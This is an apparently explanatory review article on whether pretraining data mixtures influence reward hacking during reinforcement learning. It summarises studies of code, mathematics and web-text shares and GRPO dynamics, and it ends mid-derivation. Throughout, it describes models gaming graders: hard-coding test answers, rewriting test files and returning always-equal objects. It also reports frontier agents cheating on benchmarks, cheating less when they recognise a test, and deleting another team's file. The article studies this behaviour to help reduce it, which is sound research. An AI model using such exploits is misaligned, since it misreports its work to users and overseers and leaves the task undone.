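# How the pretraining data mixture affects later reward hacking and specification gaming

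## Data mixtures, reward hacking and how one might affect the other

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which a developer combines web pages, computer code, mathematics and other text to train a language model. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a model a high score on a task without achieving the task's purpose. Developers choose the mixture early in training, but reward hacking is mostly seen near the end, when the model practises on tasks graded by a computer program. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether the mixture affects reward hacking. If it does, a developer could reduce reward hacking by changing the training text, before training with rewards begins.

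### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model, 32 billion of them in the larger Olmo 3) according to how far off the prediction was. Pretraining does not reward correct or helpful answers, so if the text contains a wrong answer, the model learns to predict it.

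Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, more selective set of texts, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, while the size of each adjustment shrinks. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, defines midtraining as the stage meant to improve targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. After one more short stage of training on long documents, the developers have a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

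Post-training is the training done after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes many complete attempts at each task, called rollouts. A checker scores each rollout, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and code, the checker is often a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against tests. Reward hacking can earn high scores here because the program checks only what its author thought to check.

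The mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain. Grouping the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list gives these figures for Olmo 3:

| Kind of text | Pretraining (5.93 trillion tokens) | Midtraining (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Science PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.89% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, including research papers in LaTeX | 3.4% | 19.2% |
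| Encyclopedias and textbooks | 0.04% | none listed |
| Question-and-answer sets | none listed | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | none listed | 8.3% |
| Instructions with answers | none listed | 6.1% |

Code's share of the data nearly triples in midtraining, but this can mislead because midtraining supplies only 20 billion tokens of code, against 409 billion in pretraining. Even so, the smaller amount may matter, because Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

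A mixture's proportions can also differ from those of the available text. Code makes up about 1.5% of the 9.3 trillion tokens that the institute collected, but the institute repeated it about three times to bring its share of the mixture to 6.89%. To choose the shares, the team trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the shares, and took the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repetition. The benchmarks measure skills and knowledge, so the calculation didn't account for how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat. Choices can also differ widely between teams, or within one team from one year to the next. The team's previous model, OLMo 2, took more than 95% of its pretraining tokens from the web, according to the OLMo Team's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

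### One coding task and two ways to pass it

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A grading program runs the function on five lists and gives a reward of 1 if all five answers are right, and 0 otherwise. The honest way to earn the reward is to write a function that sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length.

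But the model works in a folder that also holds the test file. It can write a function that recognises the five lists and returns five stored answers. It can rewrite the test file so that every test passes, or return a special object that Python treats as equal to everything. All of these earn the full reward, and none of them will find the median of a sixth list. Such tricks are test-harness exploitation, the form of reward hacking that matters most for coding models. (Countdown-Code, an environment built around an arithmetic puzzle, offers a model the same choice in miniature.)

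The proxy reward, r̂, is the score the grading program assigns. The true reward, r, is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would assign. Sorting the list and returning the stored answers both earn r̂ = 1, but r is 1 for sorting and 0 for the stored answers.

Defining reward hacking as any case where r̂ exceeds r is too broad, because it includes honest mistakes that the tests miss. For example, a model that forgets to handle lists of even length will still pass if all five test lists happen to have odd length. Working definitions therefore also consider how the model got its score. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and plants known loopholes in terminal and coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, counts it as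 cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. Specification gaming is another name for the same behaviour.

Real cases can be as blatant as the invented one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the written reasoning of an OpenAI model in training whose program kept timing out. The model wrote that the tests "only call main and check return", proposed returning success immediately for empty input, and wrote "Let's hack."

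### Capability, exploit knowledge and propensity

Earlier data could affect such an episode by changing what the model can do honestly (its capability), which cheats it knows (its exploit knowledge), or how inclined it is to use them (its propensity).

Capability reduces reward hacking mainly by making cheating unnecessary. A model that finds the median nearly every time gains almost nothing from a table of stored answers. This effect weakens as tasks get harder, and when a model can't solve a task, it can only earn the reward by cheating. Capability also makes models better at cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, which a weak programmer would struggle to do.

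A model can learn exploits from training data that doesn't look like cheating. For example, Python's standard library includes an object that compares equal to everything, `unittest.mock.ANY`, to help programmers write tests. A corpus with plenty of test code is likely to contain many legitimate uses of it. The same is true of instructions for skipping a failing test or replacing a slow component with a dummy.

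Propensity is how likely a model is to reward hack when it can do the task and knows the exploit. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers exploited the scoring code on METR's tasks. When asked, they showed that they understood the user did not want this, and they disavowed it. This is the main reason to treat propensity separately, since ignorance of the user's wishes cannot explain the behavior. Pretraining text might influence propensity through the conduct it depicts, such as programmers silencing failing tests or AI systems cheating in stories and news reports.

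These influences can have opposite effects, and code is an obvious example. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 20% of its tasks honestly and hacks 2%. After retraining with more code, it solves 50% honestly and hacks 4%. The hacking rate has doubled, but hacks have fallen from 9% of rewarded attempts (2 in 22) to 7% (4 in 54). That share matters because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent. If the extra code had raised honest solutions only to 30%, the share would have risen to 12% (4 in 34). Whether more code means more cheating therefore depends on how much the code increases honest solutions relative to hacks, and on which of these percentages a study reports.

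### Proportions and content

The question is also ambiguous, because the composition of a corpus can mean its domain proportions or the content of its documents. Two mixtures may each contain 7% code, with one drawing it from carefully tested libraries and the other from homework in which students hard-coded the expected output. The second mixture would contain more examples of code that passes tests without solving the problem.

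A table of domain shares also doesn't show what the web text contains. The web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining mix span 24 topics, and the mixing procedure favoured science and software development, so a good deal of discussion about programming counts as web text. The crawl runs to the end of 2024, late enough to include papers and news stories about AI systems that game their objectives. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote many of the reasoning traces in midtraining. If those models cut corners in their reasoning and the filters missed it, Olmo 3 could pick up the habit well before reinforcement learning starts.

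A developer who cuts the share of code in the pretraining data to reduce cheating will probably also make the model worse at coding. Removing a few thousand documents that explain how to fool a test runner would reduce cheating with far less loss of coding ability, provided that those documents cause the cheating.

### Three outcomes that studies measure

Researchers look for the effect of data at three points. One is the initial hacking rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the model hacks before reinforcement learning starts. Measuring it takes little compute, but small samples can miss rare behaviour. If a model hacks once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will contain no hacks about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90), while a reinforcement learning run that samples 100,000 rollouts should contain about ten.

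Onset is the first training step at which hacking reaches a set share of rollouts, usually half. It depends on the initial hacking rate, because reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that it samples. It also depends on the difficulty of the honest task and the settings of the training algorithm. Some runs never reach the threshold, and a fair comparison has to include them.

Transfer is the change in a model's behaviour on tasks that were not part of its training. For example, a model that learned to fake test results may also cheat on other kinds of tasks. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour largely unrelated to the original tasks.

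Seeing a cheat can make AI agents much more likely to cheat on a later problem, even without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Some agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in a shared record. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. The cheat had been in the agents' working context, where a model can consult it directly. A description of a cheat among trillions of pretraining tokens is a much weaker signal, so the result makes an effect of pretraining text plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

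The pretraining mixture could change one of these three outcomes without changing the others. For example, a mixture that raises the initial rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 may make little difference by the end of a long training run, and a study that measures only the initial rate would not show whether it does.

### How common reward hacking is now

The newest frontier models differ widely in how often they reward hack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing firm Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable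 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The order near the top is uncertain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly enough to include bad ways of reaching a goal that have little in common with faking a unit test. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

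Other tests give different numbers for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs put Fable 5.2 at about 10% and Opus 5.5 at about 30%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model recognising that it is being tested.

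Results from earlier in the year were worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. In June, METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, and noted that prompt wording can also influence such rates. Measured rates of hacking depend on the combination of model, tasks and prompt.

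### What makes evidence causal

None of these figures can isolate the effect of the pretraining data. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash presumably learned from different mixtures, but they also differ in architecture, post-training and whatever their developers did to discourage cheating. Comparing models from one company has the same problem. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but the pretraining data is only one of many things that may have changed between them.

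Causal evidence needs the same training with only the data changed. In the cleanest version, a researcher copies one partly trained model, trains the two copies on equal numbers of tokens from different documents, and then gives both identical post-training, with the same tasks, the same grader and the same number of steps. Write H(D) for the hacking rate that results from data D with everything else held fixed. The effect of replacing data D₀ with D₁ is then

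E[H(D₁)] − E[H(D₀)],

where E is the average over repeated runs with different random seeds. The repetition is necessary because reinforcement learning may stumble on a rare hack in one run and miss it in the next.

Ettinger and colleagues used a design of this kind to measure capability when developing Olmo 3. In what they call a microanneal, they train a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compare it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. With question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit threads as the candidate dataset, the model scored about 2 points higher than the web-only model on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and engineering. The team also reports a 5.0-point gain on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code. That gain is measured against the model before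 the extra training, so some of it might have come from further training on almost any data. The Reddit comparison avoids this problem because both models trained on the same number of tokens.

Even a perfect comparison of this sort measures the effect of replacing one kind of data with another. Shares add up to 100%, so a larger share of code means a smaller share of something else, and replacing web chatter with code may have quite different consequences from replacing mathematics with code. A claim about "the effect of code" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the code replaced.

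Pretraining experiments are also expensive. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and 47 of those days went to pretraining and the two stages that follow it. Few researchers will repeat that with a different mixture to test whether it increases reward hacking. Instead, they intervene late, in midtraining or by adding a modest batch of documents, or they use small models. That their results apply to a full pretraining run is an assumption. Undisclosed data are another obstacle. Ettinger and colleagues observe that leading open studies of reinforcement learning with automatic checks start from models whose developers never disclosed the pretraining data. They released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from base model to reinforcement learning partly to fill that gap.

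A difference in hacking rates could come from capability, knowledge of exploits or propensity to cheat, and further measurements can help to separate these causes. Tests that the model cannot see or alter measure how often it actually solves the task. Instructing it to cheat shows which exploits it knows. An ordinary prompt, with the loophole available but unmentioned, shows how often it cheats unasked. If two copies of a model trained on different data mixtures pass the hidden tests equally often and cheat equally well on request, but one cheats far more often unasked, the change in data has altered its propensity to cheat.

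## What code, mathematics and web text do to reasoning

Most experiments on pretraining mixtures measure capability rather than cheating, usually with reasoning and coding benchmarks. They show how much changing the domain proportions can affect capability, and how well a developer can predict the effect.

Researchers have most often tested the claim that code improves reasoning in general, even on problems unrelated to programming. A program spells out every step and uses its names consistently, so a model that learns to predict programs might get better at following a chain of steps. The early evidence came from comparing finished models trained with and without much code, but those models also differed in many other ways.

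### Varying the share of code

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first experiments in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 GB of text and 50 GB of Python, and compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained on text alone. The model with code scored higher on analogies (36.1% against 32.2%), questions from China's judicial examination (28.7% against 27.0%), science questions (46.1% against 45.9%) and logic (40.9% against 36.4%). The difference on logic is probably a single question, because every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22.

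Ma and colleagues also tried adding code later, during supervised fine-tuning. This raised the text-only model's scores on logic and law but lowered them on science and analogies, and they concluded that code helps general reasoning more when it is added in pretraining. On programming, the two stages reinforced each other. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that they scored by overlap with a reference solution, fine-tuning with code brought the text-only model to 5.6 and the model that had already seen code in pretraining to 24.9.

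The comparison with PanGu had a serious flaw, though. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code saw about 42 billion tokens and PanGu only about 26.5 billion. The two models also had different vocabularies and slightly different training settings. Some of the improvement may have come from more training rather than from the code.

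Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *To Code, or Not to Code?* by holding the number of tokens fixed. They trained 64 models, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. To test how the proportion of code matters, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% and ordinary text the rest.

Reasoning scores peaked at 25% code, where they were 3.4% higher than with no code, a relative gain that would raise a score from 50 to 51.7. Scores stayed high until code reached 75% of the mixture and then fell quickly, and the all-code model scored 18.3% lower than the model without code. World knowledge scores declined throughout, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Coding scores started at zero with no code and rose linearly as the share of code increased.

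So code improved reasoning a little, up to a point, as measured by 11 benchmarks of everyday inference, such as answering questions and completing sentences. These tasks are quite different from the mathematics and programming problems on which developers now use reinforcement learning.

The timing of the code had a larger effect than its share. In another experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained each model on 400 billion tokens. A model trained on half code and half text throughout beat a text-only model by 3.2% on reasoning. A model trained first on code, and then on text with a little code, beat the text-only model by 8.8%. I calculate from my reading of the set-up that code made up a similar share of both models' tokens, about 50% for the first and 55% for the second.

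The code-first model scored about 14% below the text-only model on factual questions. A model that began with an even mix of code and text and later moved to text gained 8.2% on reasoning and 4.1% on knowledge. The same trends held at 2.8 billion parameters.

### Replacing text with code, and adding code on top

When the number of tokens is fixed, a drop in factual knowledge could come from the code itself or from the text it replaced, and the experiment can't tell which. Petty and colleagues separated the two by running the experiment in both ways. In their "competitive" setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces up to 90% of the text. In their "additive" setting, every model sees the same 132 billion tokens of text and the code comes on top. If m is the share of code, the total is then

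N_total = N_text / (1 − m),

so a mixture that is half code has 264 billion tokens. A model with more tokens gets more training, so they also trained text-only models on the larger totals. All the models had about 374 million parameters, and the team repeated each pretraining run with five random seeds.

Code helped most on tasks whose answers have a formal structure. In one, the model had to translate English sentences into a logical notation, including sentences with structures in unfamiliar positions. The fitted line rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive setting, and by 16.5 points in the additive setting. The share of answers with balanced brackets barely changed, so the models seem to have learned something about how the parts of a sentence fit together, not just how to balance brackets. Code also helped with multi-digit arithmetic, where the competitive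 models did best at 40% to 50% code.

Models trained on more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared root of a group of words, understanding implied answers and general knowledge. These scores also fell in the additive setting, where code replaced no text, so missing text can't be the whole explanation.

Petty and colleagues then tested whether code helps overall, using the many tasks in the BigBench benchmark. For each task, they measured the slope of performance against the share of code, and compared these slopes with slopes computed after shuffling the shares at random. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and the best quarter of tasks improved more (p = 0.006), but the average slope did not differ significantly. So code clearly improved performance on some tasks,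 but this test gives little reason to expect an improvement on a task picked at random.

### The order of code and mathematics

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how training on code affects mathematical reasoning. They continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in several ways, using 150 billion tokens of mathematics and, in some runs, 400 billion tokens of code or general text. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The models either reasoned in words or wrote a Python program to compute the answer.

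| Further training | GSM8K, in words | MATH, in words | GSM8K, with Python | MATH, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same amounts of code and mathematics and differed only in order. Training on code first gave 21.9% on GSM8K when the model reasoned in words, against 17.6% for the mixture. When the models used Python, the mixture scored higher on both tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model this small can't fully absorb code and mathematics at once.

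Forgetting explains much of the rest. The model solved 25.0% of the problems in the HumanEval coding benchmark after the code stage, but only 12.2% after the mathematics stage, about the same as before any of this training. The model trained on code and mathematics together solved 29.3%. With the same data, a developer would therefore choose the two-stage schedule for a model meant to reason in words and mixed training for one meant to write programs.

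GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 20% in the table has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 1.4-point gap between code-then-mathematics and mathematics alone could therefore easily be chance, but the 4.3-point gap between the two orders is large enough to take seriously.

### Which code, and which mathematics

A domain label such as "code" covers many kinds of document. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement about code. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and split what others call code into two domains. "Pure" code consists of standalone programs with the comments and explanations stripped out. The other domain consists of documents that mix code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They then replaced only the pure code with more of everything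 else, keeping the number of training tokens the same.

By their main measure, models trained with pure code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than models trained without it. The loss was greatest on hard problems, at 22.6% on MATH and 47.2% on OlympiadBench, while GSM8K showed almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pure code competes with mathematics for the training budget, and that the improvement in reasoning comes from documents that mix code with explanation.

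They repeated the experiment on four other models, two of them with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The scores, in percent, support only half of that pattern:

| Model | MATH-500, with code | MATH-500, without code | OlympiadBench, with code | OlympiadBench, without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
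| 16 experts | 24.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 | 45.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 25.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Without pure code, all four models did better on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but worse on OlympiadBench, the opposite of the headline result. The claim that code harms performance most on the hardest mathematics therefore looks doubtful, even though the effect on MATH is consistent.

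Effects within a domain were far larger than these. Removing the mathematics data cut the 32-expert model's MATH-500 score from 26.4% to 7.0%, and removing the pure code cut its HumanEval score from 47.0% to 17.7%.

An earlier result from Aryabumi and colleagues fits the idea about mixed documents. When they replaced 15% of an all-code corpus with GitHub issues, programming questions and notebooks, reasoning improved by 6.3% and coding got 9.4% worse. But replacing 10% of the all-code corpus with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions improved reasoning by 9% and coding by 44.9%. High-quality code apparently helps reasoning too, so explanation in prose can't be the only thing that helps.

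In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested different properties of code separately. They started with 120,000 programming instructions and answers in ten languages, and damaged the answers in different ways. Some changes affected structure, such as deleting all the whitespace, and others affected meaning, such as renaming every variable to a placeholder or moving comments to the wrong places. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version, in 3,331 experiments.

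Damaging the structure of code generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially on mathematics and code tasks. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real programs, except when the task was to write code. Even programs with absurd or misleading comments remained useful. These results suggest that models learn from the regular layout of steps in code, which agrees with studies that trace a model's reasoning back to its training documents. But the models in these experiments had already seen plenty of normal code before fine-tuning, and pretraining from scratch on damaged code might give very different results.

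Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematics. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, then used it to pick out the documents in their mathematics corpus that looked most like code. These tended to be solutions with indented, explicit steps. Using more of these documents while keeping the share of mathematics in the training data fixed improved mathematics scores by 17.6% and lowered coding scores by about 1%. Because that share stayed fixed, the effect came entirely from the content of the mathematics data. However, the improvement in mathematics may be due to length rather than structure. The selected documents were more than five times as long as the MATH problems that Zhao and colleagues compared them with, and longer worked solutions might help whatever their layout.

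Conversely, data labeled as belonging to a relevant domain can fail to help. Shao and colleagues trained their small model for 150 billion tokens on each of several corpora that a table of domain shares would list as mathematics. Mathematical web pages from a public collection raised its GSM8K score from 2.9% to 11.5%, and their own larger web collection raised it to 23.8%. A corpus made up mostly of research preprints left it at 2.7%. Repetition can't explain the difference, since a larger set of preprints, about twice the size of the public web collection, also failed to help.

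### Predicting the effect of a mixture

Trying every mixture at full scale would cost far too much, so developers train small models on a few mixtures and extrapolate. A mixing law is a formula for doing this. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed one that predicts loss, the penalty a model pays for assigning low probability to the actual next token. For a held-out sample of text from domain i, their formula is

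L_i(r) = c_i + k_i · exp(t_i1·r_1 + t_i2·r_2 + … + t_iM·r_M).

Here r_1 to r_M are the shares of the M training domains, which add up to 1. The constant c_i is a lower bound on the loss, k_i sets the scale, and t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i. When t_ij is negative, the loss on domain i falls as domain j's share grows. All the constants come from fitting the formula to a set of small runs.

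Suppose a developer trains three small models on 0%, 20% and 40% code, with the rest being web text, and measures each model's loss on both domains.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 2.84 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 2.90 |
| 60% (predicted) | 1.22 | 2.99 |

The loss on code falls by 0.40 and then by 0.24, so each extra 20% of code brings 0.6 times the improvement of the one before, which is the exponential pattern in the formula. The next 20% should lower the loss by 0.6 × 0.24 ≈ 0.14, to about 1.22, and the floor is 2.00 − 0.40/(1 − 0.6) = 1.00. The loss on web text rises by 0.04 and then by 0.06, a factor of 1.5, so the next rise should be 0.09.

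The fitted curves predict both losses for a given mixture, but the developer has to choose how to weight them. With equal weights, the predicted best mixture is about 60% code, a share that none of the three models was trained on. If web text counts three times as much, the best share of code drops to about 36%.

RegMix, a method from Liu and colleagues (2025), doesn't use a fixed formula and is similar to the Allen Institute's search for Olmo 3's mixture. The developer trains very small models on random mixtures, fits a regression to the results, uses it to score a huge number of untried mixtures with very little compute, and trains the full-size model on the mixture with the best predicted score. The method relies on the ranking of mixtures staying the same as models grow, but the small models don't have to predict the large model's actual score.

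### When small models and low losses mislead

That ranking can change with model size. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They compared RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered collection of web pages, with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational ones. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the small model did 5.0 points better with the educational pages, but the larger model did 4.4 points worse. A developer who relied on the small model's results would have made the wrong choice for the larger model on this skill. On science questions, the educational pages helped at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

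Some of this may not be due to the web pages, because the mixtures with RefinedWeb also used a different code collection from those with FineWeb-Edu. The reversed result is still a bad sign for small-scale tests.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether a mixture's effects persist after fine-tuning. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine models' scores before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for the small models and 0.59 for the larger ones. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, it was 0.99, so the mixture's effects were almost unchanged. For a test of word meanings, it was −0.43 at the larger size, so mixtures that scored higher before fine-tuning tended to score lower afterwards. With only nine mixtures, the correlation for any single benchmark is imprecise. A correlation of 0.59, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to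 0.9. The averages are more informative, and they suggest that fine-tuning preserves some of a mixture's effects but not others.

A falling loss on some type of text also doesn't mean the model is learning anything useful from it. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, trained small models on a corpus that was always 70% ordinary Python. The other 30% came from three sources: programming instructions with answers, a set of 12 synthetic tasks related to programming, and 15 standard test tasks such as copying a sequence. Rubin then fine-tuned every model in the same way and measured how many of HumanEval's 164 problems each could solve at least once in 20 tries.

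The 12 synthetic tasks looked valuable by the usual standard, since for 10 of them (6 after correcting for testing many tasks at once) the loss fell faster when the model saw more examples. But a model that got its whole 30% from these tasks solved only 15.9% of the problems, compared with 16.5% for plain Python and 19.5% for instruction data alone. The tasks did help as a supplement to the instruction data, and a mix of three parts instructions to one part synthetic tasks gave the best result, 22.6%.

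Rubin then let an algorithm choose the mixture during training. It gave more weight to whichever data was expected to reduce loss the most, and within 5,000 steps it had cut the instruction data to less than 5% of the adjustable part of the mixture. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower than models with fixed mixtures. The failure of this algorithm is better supported than the exact best mixture, because the fine-tuning stage used the same instruction data, which gives that source an advantage, and because the difference between 22.6% and 19.5% is only five problems out of 164.

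A developer can avoid part of this problem by predicting benchmark scores directly, as the Olmo 3 team did. Extending such a search to cheating would be harder because very small models may be too weak to cheat in interesting ways.

### Earlier data and the gains from reinforcement learning

The mixture can also affect how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning, the stage at which hacks earn rewards.

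In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. When Shao and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, the most common answer was right more often after reinforcement learning, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. If that is typical, the earlier data largely determines which abilities reinforcement learning can strengthen.

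*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compares two models of about 3 billion parameters after the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 improved much more than Meta's Llama 3.2. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and back out of dead ends, while Llama seldom did. When Llama was fine-tuned on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Continued pretraining on mathematical text rich in the same habits also closed the gap.

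The examples helped Llama by showing it a way of working, even when their answers were wrong, and reinforcement learning then made that approach effective. This matters for reward hacking because a model could in principle learn a habit of looking for flaws in the grader the same way, although Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about midtraining in *OctoThinker* (2025). Llama models gained more from reinforcement learning after midtraining on high-quality mathematics, but not after midtraining on another mathematical corpus. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), NVIDIA researchers caution that work on inserting reasoning habits has used small datasets and narrow tasks, so it is unclear whether the results hold for larger and more varied data.

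Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University controlled every stage of training to avoid relying on models with undisclosed training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), they compared models with the same total compute. Models that split it between midtraining and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on hard, unfamiliar problems than models that used it all for reinforcement learning. The researchers also found that a model could transfer its reasoning to a rare type of context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though a small number was enough. If the same holds for exploits, a few documents about cheating could have an effect far out of proportion to their share of the corpus.

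None of these studies measured cheating, so estimating its share of rewards from their results requires an assumed hacking rate. The 32-expert model of Zhao and colleagues solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems with pure code in its pretraining data and 17.7% without. If both versions also hacked 2% of similar tasks during reinforcement learning, hacks would make up about 4% of the first version's rewarded attempts and 10% of the second's. Removing code would then more than double the share of rewards that go to cheating. But if the version with code hacked 6% of tasks because it had learned more ways to hack, its share would be about 11% and its advantage would disappear. No mixture experiment has yet recorded the hacking rates needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

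## How reinforcement learning amplifies a tendency the model already has

When hacking rates haven't been measured, we need some theory about reinforcement learning to link a data mixture to later cheating. Most of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each task, GRPO compares the scores of a group of rollouts, then makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Earlier training data can affect this process by changing how often the model hacks at the start and how often it solves the tasks honestly.

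### The chance of finding a hack

GRPO can reinforce a hack only if the model samples one. If each rollout independently hacks with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of containing a hack, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 1.6% chance of including at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 6.2% chance. Each training step covers many tasks, so a step with 16 groups of 16 rollouts has a 23% chance of including a hack. At that rate, the first hack should appear after four or five steps on average.

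Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% would bring the first hack forward by only about two steps. Differences in p matter more when hacks are very rare. If p is one in a million, the first hack would take about 3,900 steps on average, which is longer than many runs. If p is one in 10,000, it would take about 40. So pretraining data could speed up discovery more by introducing the model to an obscure exploit than by making a familiar one somewhat more common.

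### How strongly a reward reinforces a hack

Suppose that k of the G rollouts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √((k/G)(1 − k/G)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that rollout's probability. For a rewarded rollout it is

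A = (1 − k/G) / √((k/G)(1 − k/G)) = √((G − k)/k).

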